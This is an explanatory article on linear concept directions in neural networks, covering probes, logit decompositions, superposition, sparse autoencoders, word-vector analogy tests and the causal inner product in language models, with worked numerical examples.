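# Linear concepts in language and image-text models, and the use of sparse linear probes to explain classifications

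## Activations, concept directions and linear classifiers

A neural network converts a word, a text or an image into a list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. In many networks, properties that people can name, such as "French text" or "wearing glasses", correspond approximately to directions in the space of those lists. Where this holds, simple arithmetic can break a classification into contributions from each named property. For example, pointy ears might add to the score for "cat", and a leash might subtract from it. Researchers use these breakdowns to explain individual decisions and to find classifiers that rely on the wrong evidence.

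### Vectors, directions and scores

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes for an input at a given layer. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but a two-entry activation such as h = (2, 1) is enough to show the arithmetic. An embedding is an activation that represents a whole word, text or image, such as a single vector for a photograph of a cat.

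A concept is a property of the input that a person can name. A concept direction is a vector such that moving an activation along it changes how strongly the network represents that one concept. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "pointy ears" and (0, 1) is the direction for "leash". Adding (1, 0) to the activation (2, 1) gives (3, 1), which represents "pointy ears" more strongly and leaves "leash" unchanged. In real networks, concept directions usually have many nonzero entries. The best-known example of a concept direction comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

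The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, though Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that its exact versions differ. A practical reason to expect something like it is that most of the computation in a network consists of linear functions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A linear function can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept is a direction.

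The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (2, 1)·(0.5, −1) = 1 − 1 = 0. If one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it, so (2, 1)·(1, 0) = 2. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though one is twice as long as the other. The vectors (2, 1) and (0.5, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

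How far an activation extends along a concept direction can mean different things for different kinds of concept. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept that for properties that come in degrees, such as loudness, it measures how much of the property the input contains. For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they argue that it is better understood as how salient the bridge is in the input, or how much evidence there is for it.

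A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a constant b, and computes a score w·h + b, called the logit, for an activation h. With w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, the activation (2, 1) gets a logit of 0.2. A classifier with several classes has a weight vector and a constant for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For instance, logits of 0 and 1 become about 27% and 73%.

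A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a fixed network, for example to tell photographs with a leash from photographs without one. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and found that the probes' error in predicting the class fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They also found that in a small network for recognising digits, random, untrained layers were enough to reduce the probe error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore shows that information is easy to read from an activation, but not that the network learned to put it there or uses it.

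### The decision layer

Most deep classifiers end in a linear classifier. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) therefore treats a network as two parts. The feature extractor does all the non-linear computation and turns the input into a final activation h. The linear decision layer then computes a logit w·h + b for each class, where w and b are that class's weights and bias.

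The decision layer is simple but hard to interpret because it has so many weights. In ResNet-50, the final activation has 2,048 entries, which makes about two million weights for 1,000 classes. Wong and colleagues found that the largest weights alone give a poor picture of the layer because the evidence is spread over the whole activation. When they restricted the layer to its ten highest-weighted entries, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 74% to 58%, and when they removed only those ten, it was still 55%. However, they could fit a replacement layer that used only 20 to 30 entries per class and lost little accuracy. A probe of this kind, with non-zero weights on only a few inputs, is called a sparse probe.

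A single entry of an activation often responds to several unrelated things, so a linear probe that uses only a few entries can still be hard to interpret. To explain a classification in terms of concepts such as ears and leashes, we must first rewrite the activation in terms of concept directions.

### How a logit splits into concept contributions

Suppose that v₁, v₂, …, vₖ are concept directions and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

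h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + e

Each number cᵢ is the strength of concept i in this input. The vector e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the chosen concepts fail to rebuild. The logit is w·h + b, and the dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. So:

w·h + b = c₁(w·v₁) + c₂(w·v₂) + … + cₖ(w·vₖ) + w·e + b

The concept contribution cᵢ(w·vᵢ) is the strength of the concept in the input, cᵢ, times the classifier's weight on the concept's direction, w·vᵢ. The logit is the sum of these contributions, an unexplained part w·e, and the constant b.

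In the example, v₁ = (1, 0) represents "pointy ears", v₂ = (0, 1) represents "leash", h = (2, 1), and w = (0.5, −1) is the weight vector for "cat". The strengths are 2 and 1, and e is zero. The weights are w·v₁ = 0.5 and w·v₂ = −1. The ears contribute 2 × 0.5 = +1 and the leash contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, so they cancel and leave a logit of b. A photograph with neither pointy ears nor a leash, h = (0, 0), also gets a logit of b. The logits are the same, but the contributions show that the first photograph has strong evidence both for and against "cat", while the second has none.

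The example also shows why strength and contribution need separate names. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn. "Grass" may be a large component of the activation and still matter little for the class, which in the terms above means that its direction is nearly perpendicular to w. They also prove that deleting a concept from the final activation, by setting cᵢ to zero, changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so ranking concepts by contribution gives the best possible order in which to delete them. Several popular importance measures produce the same ranking. This guarantee does not hold in earlier layers, because non-linear steps lie between the concept and the logit.

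In image models, the parts of a picture where a concept is present can differ from the parts where it affects the output. *FaCT* (2025) therefore distinguishes a concept's activation, summed over all positions in the image, from its contribution, which weights each position by its effect on the logit. In practice, the heatmaps for the two quantities were indistinguishable.

One can also decompose the classifier's weights instead of the activation. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that writes each class's weight vector w as a combination of concept vectors. The algebra is much the same, and so is the limitation that any part of w the concepts cannot reconstruct is left unexplained.

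The identity is true for any vectors, even random ones, because e contains whatever they miss. If the analyst in the example had only thought of "pointy ears", the error would be e = (0, 1), and the explanation would consist of +1 for the ears and an unexplained −1. The quantity to report is w·e, the error's contribution to the logit. The length of e can mislead, since an error of (20, 10) is far longer than the activation itself but contributes nothing to this logit because it is perpendicular to w. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) is a good example to follow. Its decomposition lists the concepts in the image, the concepts in an artificial baseline for which the prediction is uncertain, a correction for imperfectly learned directions, and a residual.

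### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

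Superposition causes interference between concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers the right answer exactly. If all three concepts are present equally, their vectors add up to zero, and no method can distinguish this activation from one that contains no concepts. Superposition therefore works only as long as few concepts occur together.

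Storing several concepts in one dimension limits what a linear probe can find. Shi and colleagues take two concepts stored in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear readout explains half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. A readout that first sets negative values to zero explains about 99% when each concept occurs in one input in a hundred. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

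The number of overlapping directions that fit depends on how much overlap one tolerates, and for a fixed tolerance it grows exponentially with the dimension. The Welch bound, a classical lower limit on overlap which Shi and colleagues state, implies that among 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be almost six degrees away from a right angle. This rules out an estimate, repeated by Beckmann and Queloz, that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at angles between 88 and 92 degrees. The clean geometry comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

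### Dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and CLIP

A dictionary is a set of vectors v₁, …, vₖ, one per concept, whose weighted sums approximate the activations. Fel and colleagues show that several older methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers find a dictionary with a small reconstruction error and differ only in the constraints they impose. These constraints affect both the error and the stability of the directions. On ResNet-50, principal component analysis, which requires directions at right angles, had the lowest error of the three methods they compared, but its directions changed the most when they recomputed them from different subsets of the images.

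A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary and describes each activation with a few of its entries. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strengths cᵢ from h. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as ĥ = a + c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ, where a is a fixed offset. (In the logit, the offset only adds the constant w·a.) Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small on average:

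‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active entries. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The dictionary can have many more entries than there are dimensions, which is why researchers hope that it undoes superposition. Its entries, the learned features, have no names at first, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and propose a description. Researchers now mostly use language models for this.

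With more vectors than dimensions, however, there is more than one way to rebuild the same activation. Adding a third vector of length 1, v₃ = (0.71, 0.71), to the example gives a second way to write (2, 1), as 1v₁ + 1.41v₃ instead of 2v₁ + 1v₂. The second version has the lower penalty, because its strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3, so it is the one chosen. The contributions change from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5, although the activation, the classifier and the logit stay the same. The choice between the two versions does not depend on the classifier.

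A good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary contains the concepts the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on synthetic data with 128 known directions. An autoencoder that could use 20 entries per input recovered 98.4% of the directions, but one that could use 50 recovered 23.4%, even though more entries should make reconstruction easier.

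One can also choose the names first and then find a vector for each. For images, the usual tool is CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that the embeddings of an image and its caption are close together and the embeddings of mismatched pairs are far apart. The embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" can then serve as the weight vector of a linear classifier for images.

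Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, combined these ideas to explain an ordinary image classifier without changing it. For each class, a language model proposed 25 concepts, CLIP estimated where they appeared in each image, and the method learned the directions that best rebuilt the classifier's activations from those estimates. Across 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt activations led to the same predictions as the originals. When the researchers removed CLIP and let the concept strengths vary freely, the predictions were preserved just as well, but deleting the top-ranked concepts disrupted them much less. Matching the classifier's output is evidently a weak test of an explanation. The percentage given to each concept is its share of the reconstruction, and the formula does not contain w, so grass behind a St Bernard could score highly even if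 it had little effect on the classification.

These difficulties suggest first testing whether the network represents the relevant concepts as directions, since otherwise the vectors vᵢ would not represent those concepts. The analyst then chooses the concepts and decomposes activations into strengths and an error. Next, a sparse probe on the strengths shows which few concepts are enough to predict the class. Finally, the analyst checks the explanation against the classifier by measuring what remains in w·e and by intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an activation or a weight to see how the output responds.

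## Solving word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

The word embeddings behind the "king" and "queen" example give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. If the example holds, one can find "queen" by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman". In 2013 this method gave correct answers to almost two thirds of a large set of test questions, on subjects from capital cities to verb endings. Later work showed that much of this success depended on how researchers scored the answers, although some of the regularity is real.

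### Learning word vectors from neighbouring words

word2vec is a program that learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near one another. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced its two versions. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. The skip-gram model takes one word and predicts its neighbours. Neither model has a non-linear hidden layer, which made training cheap enough for billions of words of text.

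In the skip-gram model, each word i has a vector vᵢ, used when it is the input, and a vector uᵢ, used when it is a possible neighbour. The score for word j as a neighbour of word i is the dot product uⱼ·vᵢ, and a softmax over the whole vocabulary turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the vectors to increase the average log probability of the neighbours that occur in the training text. The model has to make similar predictions for words that appear in similar contexts, so those words end up with similar vectors.

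A softmax over a vocabulary of perhaps a million words is slow to compute. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a simpler task called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours i and j, the program draws k random words n₁, …, nₖ and tries to increase

log σ(uⱼ·vᵢ) + log σ(−uₙ₁·vᵢ) + … + log σ(−uₙₖ·vᵢ)

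where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. The first term rewards a high score for the real pair, and the others reward low scores for the random pairs. With a large corpus, two to five random words are enough. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" near "Paris" is more informative than seeing it near "the".

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other widely used method of the period, counts how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus, then fits vectors to those counts.

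### The analogy test

An analogy question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", for example "man is to woman as king is to what?" The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Compute b − a + c, here woman − man + king.
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the result.
3. Remove a, b and c from the ranking.
4. Count the answer as correct only if the top remaining word is exactly the expected one.

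Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories. Of these, 8,869 were about meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family relations, and 10,675 were about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. They made the questions by combining word pairs from short lists, so the number of underlying facts is much smaller. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from a list of 68 American cities and their states.

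The best model, a skip-gram model with 1,000-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words of news text, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get almost none right, and synonyms of the expected word counted as mistakes. In a comparison on a smaller corpus, skip-gram vectors scored 55% on questions about meaning and 59% on questions about grammar, while those from a recurrent neural network scored 9% and 36%. The mistakes were often reasonable. Given "copper" and "Cu", the vectors produced "Zn" for "zinc" but "plutonium" for "uranium". Given "Japan" and "sushi", they produced "bratwurst" for "Germany" and "tapas" for "France".

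When the researchers averaged the differences from ten example pairs instead of using one pair, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. This also supports the idea of a shared direction, because averaging would preserve the part common to all the differences and cancel much of what is specific to each pair.

### Why the input words have to be excluded

Step 3 looks like a technicality, and Mikolov and colleagues mention it only in a parenthesis. A small example shows how much can depend on it. Let man = (1, 0), woman = (1, 0.2), king = (3, 0) and queen = (3, 1). Then woman − man + king = (3, 0.2), and the cosine similarities are:

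| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to (3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 0) | 0.998 |
| man | (1, 0) | 0.998 |
| woman | (1, 0.2) | 0.991 |
| queen | (3, 1) | 0.968 |

"Queen" ranks last of the four words, and the test returns it only because it excludes the other three. The two differences in this example point in exactly the same direction, but the difference from "king" to "queen" is five times as long as the one from "man" to "woman", so the sum stays close to "king".

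Real embeddings behave similarly. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test on skip-gram vectors without excluding the words in the question. The nearest word to the sum was c, the equivalent of "king", in 93% of cases and b, the equivalent of "woman", in another 5%. If a program succeeds only when those words are excluded, its success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors, even though a person solving the puzzle would also rule them out.

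When c is excluded from the possible answers, the method often returns one of c's close neighbours, which may be correct for reasons unrelated to the analogy. Linzen therefore tried methods that use only part of the question. The full method scored 60% overall, while choosing the nearest neighbour of c scored about 24% and choosing the word closest to b and c together scored about 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was correct 70% of the time, since the closest word to a singular noun such as "banana" is often its plural. Even reversing the direction, by computing a − b + c, gave the right plural 45% of the time.

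Linzen also reversed the questions. If the test measured only whether differences are consistent, going from "Greece" to "Athens" should be as easy as going from "Athens" to "Greece", because only the sign of the difference changes. But accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, though the reversed question is also unfair there because a state has many cities. The categories with lower accuracy on the reversed test were mostly those where the nearest-neighbour method was also less accurate. About half of the overall score therefore depends on the complete difference b − a, and cruder methods can achieve the rest.

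Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the sum stays so close to c because the difference b − a is usually too small to move c very far. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) examined this and found that the main problem was that b − a varied too much between word pairs, not that it was too small.

Some algebra shows how similar they would need to be. If all vectors have length 1, the right answer x beats c when

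(x − c)·(b − a) > 1 − x·c

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of x − c. If the differences x − c and b − a are equally long, the condition requires their cosine similarity to be above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In 300 dimensions, two random vectors rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.15, so differences with a similarity of 0.4 would have a lot in common, but the embedding would still fail every question. The test without exclusions is therefore too strict to detect a moderately consistent direction, while the usual version is too lenient. *Analogies minus analogy test* used two measures designed to avoid these problems and found that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

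### Relations that fail

The original questions also covered an unusually easy set of relations. Two of the five categories about meaning were about capitals and their countries, and they made up 57% of the questions about meaning. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to test a broader range of relations. BATS has 99,200 questions about 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each, and accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable.

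GloVe originally reached about 75% on the standard test. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on that test but only 28.5% on BATS. Lee and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to tie any claim about linear representations to a particular model, dataset and set of concepts.

Gladkova and colleagues give exact figures by relation for a second kind of embedding, which they made by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts. These vectors scored lower on average than GloVe, but broadly the same relations were easy and hard for both. A selection shows the range:

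| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Verb and -ing form | follow : following | 71% |
| Comparative | strong : stronger | 61% |
| Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Verb with re- | create : recreate | 24% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
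| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Verb and doer | provide : provider | 2% |
| Animal and young | cat : kitten | 2% |
| Noun with -less | life : lifeless | 0% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

Adding and subtracting vectors works well for inflections, which change a word's grammatical form but not its basic meaning. It works badly for most relations that form a new word with a prefix or suffix, and for most dictionary relations, such as those between synonyms or between a whole and its parts. Even for the male–female relation, the source of the most famous example, it works only a quarter of the time.

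The distance between word vectors explains much of this pattern. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell as the answer's vector got further from those of the words in the question. "Students" appears in much the same contexts as "student", while "government" and "govern" are different parts of speech and appear near different words. A word has hundreds of relations to other words, and its vector cannot be close to all of those words at once. A score on the analogy test therefore partly measures whether the test's designers chose relations that put words close together.

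Other failures are due to the test itself. The right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the test excludes. Some questions have no single right answer. The answer to "trout is to river as lion is to what?" could reasonably be "den", "savanna" or "zoo".

### What the test says about concept directions

The analogy test seems to ask whether a relation has a constant direction, but the calculation rewards something looser. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that if all word vectors have length 1, choosing the word x closest to b − a + c is the same as choosing the word with the highest value of

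cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

The method looks for a word that is similar to b and c and different from a, adding the first two similarities and subtracting the third. One large similarity can dominate the sum. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returns "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". In vectors made directly from co-occurrence counts, Mosul scores 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244 and Iraq scores 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, as it should be, but Mosul's lead in similarity to Baghdad is larger.

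Levy and Goldberg also tested direction by itself. They looked for the word x for which x − c pointed most nearly in the same direction as b − a, regardless of distance. Accuracy on the standard questions dropped from 62.7% to 14.5%. This may be because many distant words in a large vocabulary can match the direction by chance or because they share only part of the meaning. In the toy example, a word at (3, 50) lies in exactly the same direction from "king" as "queen" does, but is far from both. On a different test, which supplied a list of candidate word pairs to rank, matching the direction alone scored 44.8%, against 38.5% for the usual arithmetic. The direction of a difference therefore contains information about the relation, but it is rarely enough to pick one word out of nearly 200,000.

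The differences also vary from pair to pair, even for a simple relation like adding "re-" to a verb. Rogers and colleagues asked for the counterpart of "marry" using ten example pairs. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other nine pairs led to "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the differences between the example pairs must have caused the failures. A single word pair gives a poor estimate of a concept direction, which fits the gain Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging ten pairs.

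Word vectors can contain the relevant information even when the arithmetic scores poorly. Rogers and colleagues compared the arithmetic with a method called LRCos, which trains a classifier on many examples of the target class. To find "queen", it learns what distinguishes words such as "sister", "wife" and "woman" from randomly chosen words, then looks for a word of that class close to "king". LRCos was much more accurate on BATS and did equally well whether or not it excluded the input words. It does not require every pair to differ in the same way, but it still does better when the answer is close to c. It also works only for relations whose answers form a coherent class, so it does not work for synonyms, for example.

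It is also unclear which concept the difference between two word vectors represents. The difference between "man" and "woman" might represent being female, but it also includes every other difference in how English texts use the two words. "Queen" differs from "king" in other ways, partly because Queen is the name of a band. The arithmetic also cannot distinguish the relation from the things it relates. Because b − a + c equals c − a + b, "marry is to remarry as write is to what?" produces the same vector as "marry is to write as remarry is to what?"

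The evidence for directions in word embeddings is therefore strongest for relations such as capitals and comparatives, where the arithmetic clearly beats simpler methods. A more direct test is to compare the vector differences of many word pairs with one another. Later work on language models applies the same idea to pairs that differ in one concept. The analogy test cannot show that a network relies on a direction, because it uses only the finished word vectors.

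### Why word analogies arise

Word2vec is not trained on analogies, so any regularity must come from the statistics of the text. Levy and Goldberg found that it was already present in simple counts, so the neural network had evidently preserved existing patterns rather than created new ones. They gave each word a vector with one entry for every possible neighbouring word and position, and each entry measured how strongly the two were associated. With the standard arithmetic, these vectors answered 45% of the questions, compared with 63% for word2vec. When Levy and Goldberg multiplied and divided the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, so that no single one could dominate, the scores rose to 68% for the count vectors and 67% for word2vec.

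The measure of association is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words i and j it is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the words together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of these values, shifted by a constant. To factorise the table means to find vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries. The reason lies in the training task. The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is real and not random. If the random words come up in proportion to their frequency, with k of them for each real neighbour, those odds are P(i, j)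 / (k P(i)P(j)). The ideal dot product uⱼ·vᵢ is therefore PMI(i, j) − log k. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than the table has columns, so they can only approximate it.

Adding two word vectors can combine their meanings. Mikolov and colleagues explained that if vectors correspond to log probabilities, adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours words that are likely to appear near both words. For example, the four nearest entries to "Russian" + "river" were "Moscow", "Volga River", "upriver" and "Russia".

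Subtraction works in a similar way. Suppose that "he" is three times as common near "man" as near "woman", and three times as common near "king" as near "queen", while "throne" is equally common near both members of each pair. If the two pairs have matching ratios for every word in the vocabulary, taking logarithms turns the equal ratios into equal differences, so the rows of the PMI table satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly. Several earlier papers developed this argument, but it does not explain why the ratios should match or how many dimensions the vectors need.

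Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived the matching ratios from a simple model of language. In their model, every word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. With the two attributes "royal" and "female", "man" is (−1, −1), "woman" is (−1, +1), "king" is (+1, −1) and "queen" is (+1, +1). The main assumption is that each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others. The ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) is then a product with one factor per attribute, and PMI is a sum with one term per attribute. If a and b are now the values of one attribute in words i and j, its term has the form

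δ + η(a + b) + γab

where δ, η and γ are constants for that attribute. For any fixed word j, this is a linear function of a. It follows that each word's vector is a fixed offset plus the sum of one vector per attribute, multiplied by +1 or −1. In other words, every attribute has its own direction, and analogies hold exactly.

The model reproduces several observations about real embeddings. First, the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table, its top eigenvectors, already separate words by meaning. In the model, these patterns correspond to single attributes if the attributes have weak effects of similar size. Second, analogies improve as the vectors get more dimensions and then level off, because each new dimension can add another attribute until all d are present. Third, analogies work better with the logarithm of the ratios than with the raw ratios. The raw ratios also contain patterns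 for combinations of attributes, such as royal and female together, which disrupt the arithmetic as the number of dimensions grows. The logarithm also worked better in vectors made from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

The fourth and most surprising observation is that analogies still work even if one removes from the corpus all the text in which the two members of a pair occur together, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". This is because information about the attribute is spread over the words' co-occurrences with all other words. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries, and removing every pair that differs only in "female" changes only 256 entries. As the number of attributes grows, the effect of this change becomes negligible compared with the patterns for the attributes. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding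 entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

The model starts with a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has, but this doesn't matter much. With 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, added noise, and still got excellent results. Treating the attributes as independent is a more serious simplification. They acknowledge that words such as "bank" have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. In their noiseless model, woman − man + king exactly equals "queen", whereas in real embeddings the sum is usually closest to "king".

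The model may also explain the failures on BATS. "Stronger" is plausibly "strong" with one attribute changed, and this change affects the surrounding words in much the same way as the change from "tall" to "taller". Going from "fox" to "den" changes more than one attribute, so there is no reason to expect the same step to lead from "dog" to "kennel". If this is right, the arithmetic should work for properties that many words share and that affect their contexts uniformly, and fail for facts specific to each word. Language models learn by predicting the next token instead of fitting a table of counts, so separate theories and tests are needed to determine whether they have similar directions.

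## Testing whether a language model represents a concept as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. The same word can have different activations in different sentences, and a concept may be easier to read at some layers than at others. Researchers have found directions for the squares of an Othello board, the truth of simple statements, the location of cities and the sentiment of reviews. For several of these, moving activations along the direction changes the model's output as expected. Each result applies to a particular model, layer and definition of the concept, and finding a concept in an activation does not show that the model uses it.

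### Versions of the hypothesis

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all the concepts they use as directions, while the weak version is that they represent some of them this way. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues compare the two and cite several counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a concept without a direction doesn't contradict the claim that some concepts have one.

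Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things that researchers mean when they call a concept linear:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all point in the same direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
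- Intervention: adding a vector to an activation changes this concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved that the three are connected in the last layer of a language model. The last step of the model is a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. If h is the final activation and u(y) is the weight vector, or output vector, for the word y, then the logit of y is h·u(y). The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the logit, so

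log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a linear probe for whether the next word will be "queen" or "king". If "woman" and "man" differ in the same direction, the same probe works for them. A probe trained on labelled texts can give a different direction. For example, if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness.

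### The causal inner product

Changing a concept requires a different vector from reading it. Suppose a model knows only four words, with the output vectors king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1. But it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so it makes the output more French as well as more female. Adding (1, −1) instead makes the output more female without making it more French, because its dot product is 1 with the male–female step and 0 with the English–French step.

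Park and colleagues found a way to calculate such vectors. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as sex and language do in the example. A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. The version they use is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. For the four words, C⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by the male–female step gives (4, −4), which is four times the vector that changed sex without changing language. The causal inner product of the two steps is (4, −4)·(1, 1) = 0, whereas their ordinary dot product is 1.

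The formula assumes that the two concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a randomly chosen word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a woman. The formula also gives only one of many inner products that meet the conditions. But the ordinary dot product has no special status either, because doubling the first entry of every output vector and halving the first entry of every final activation would change the angles between the output vectors without changing the model's probabilities.

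Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from the analogy test set BATS, in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. For each concept, they took the difference between the model's representations of the two words in each pair. They averaged these differences over all pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way as the average. For 26 concepts, the pairs matched the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, on which word vectors had also done badly.

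The directions also worked for measurement and intervention. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. Adding the vector for "female" to the activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". At higher strengths, "king" dropped out of the five most likely words, which then included "lady" and "woman".

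### Why right angles are weak evidence

Most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to one another under the causal inner product. This is weak evidence that the model represents different concepts separately, because almost any set of vectors would give a similar result, as Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) showed in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B, the model they examined, n is 2,048, so the typical size is about 0.02.

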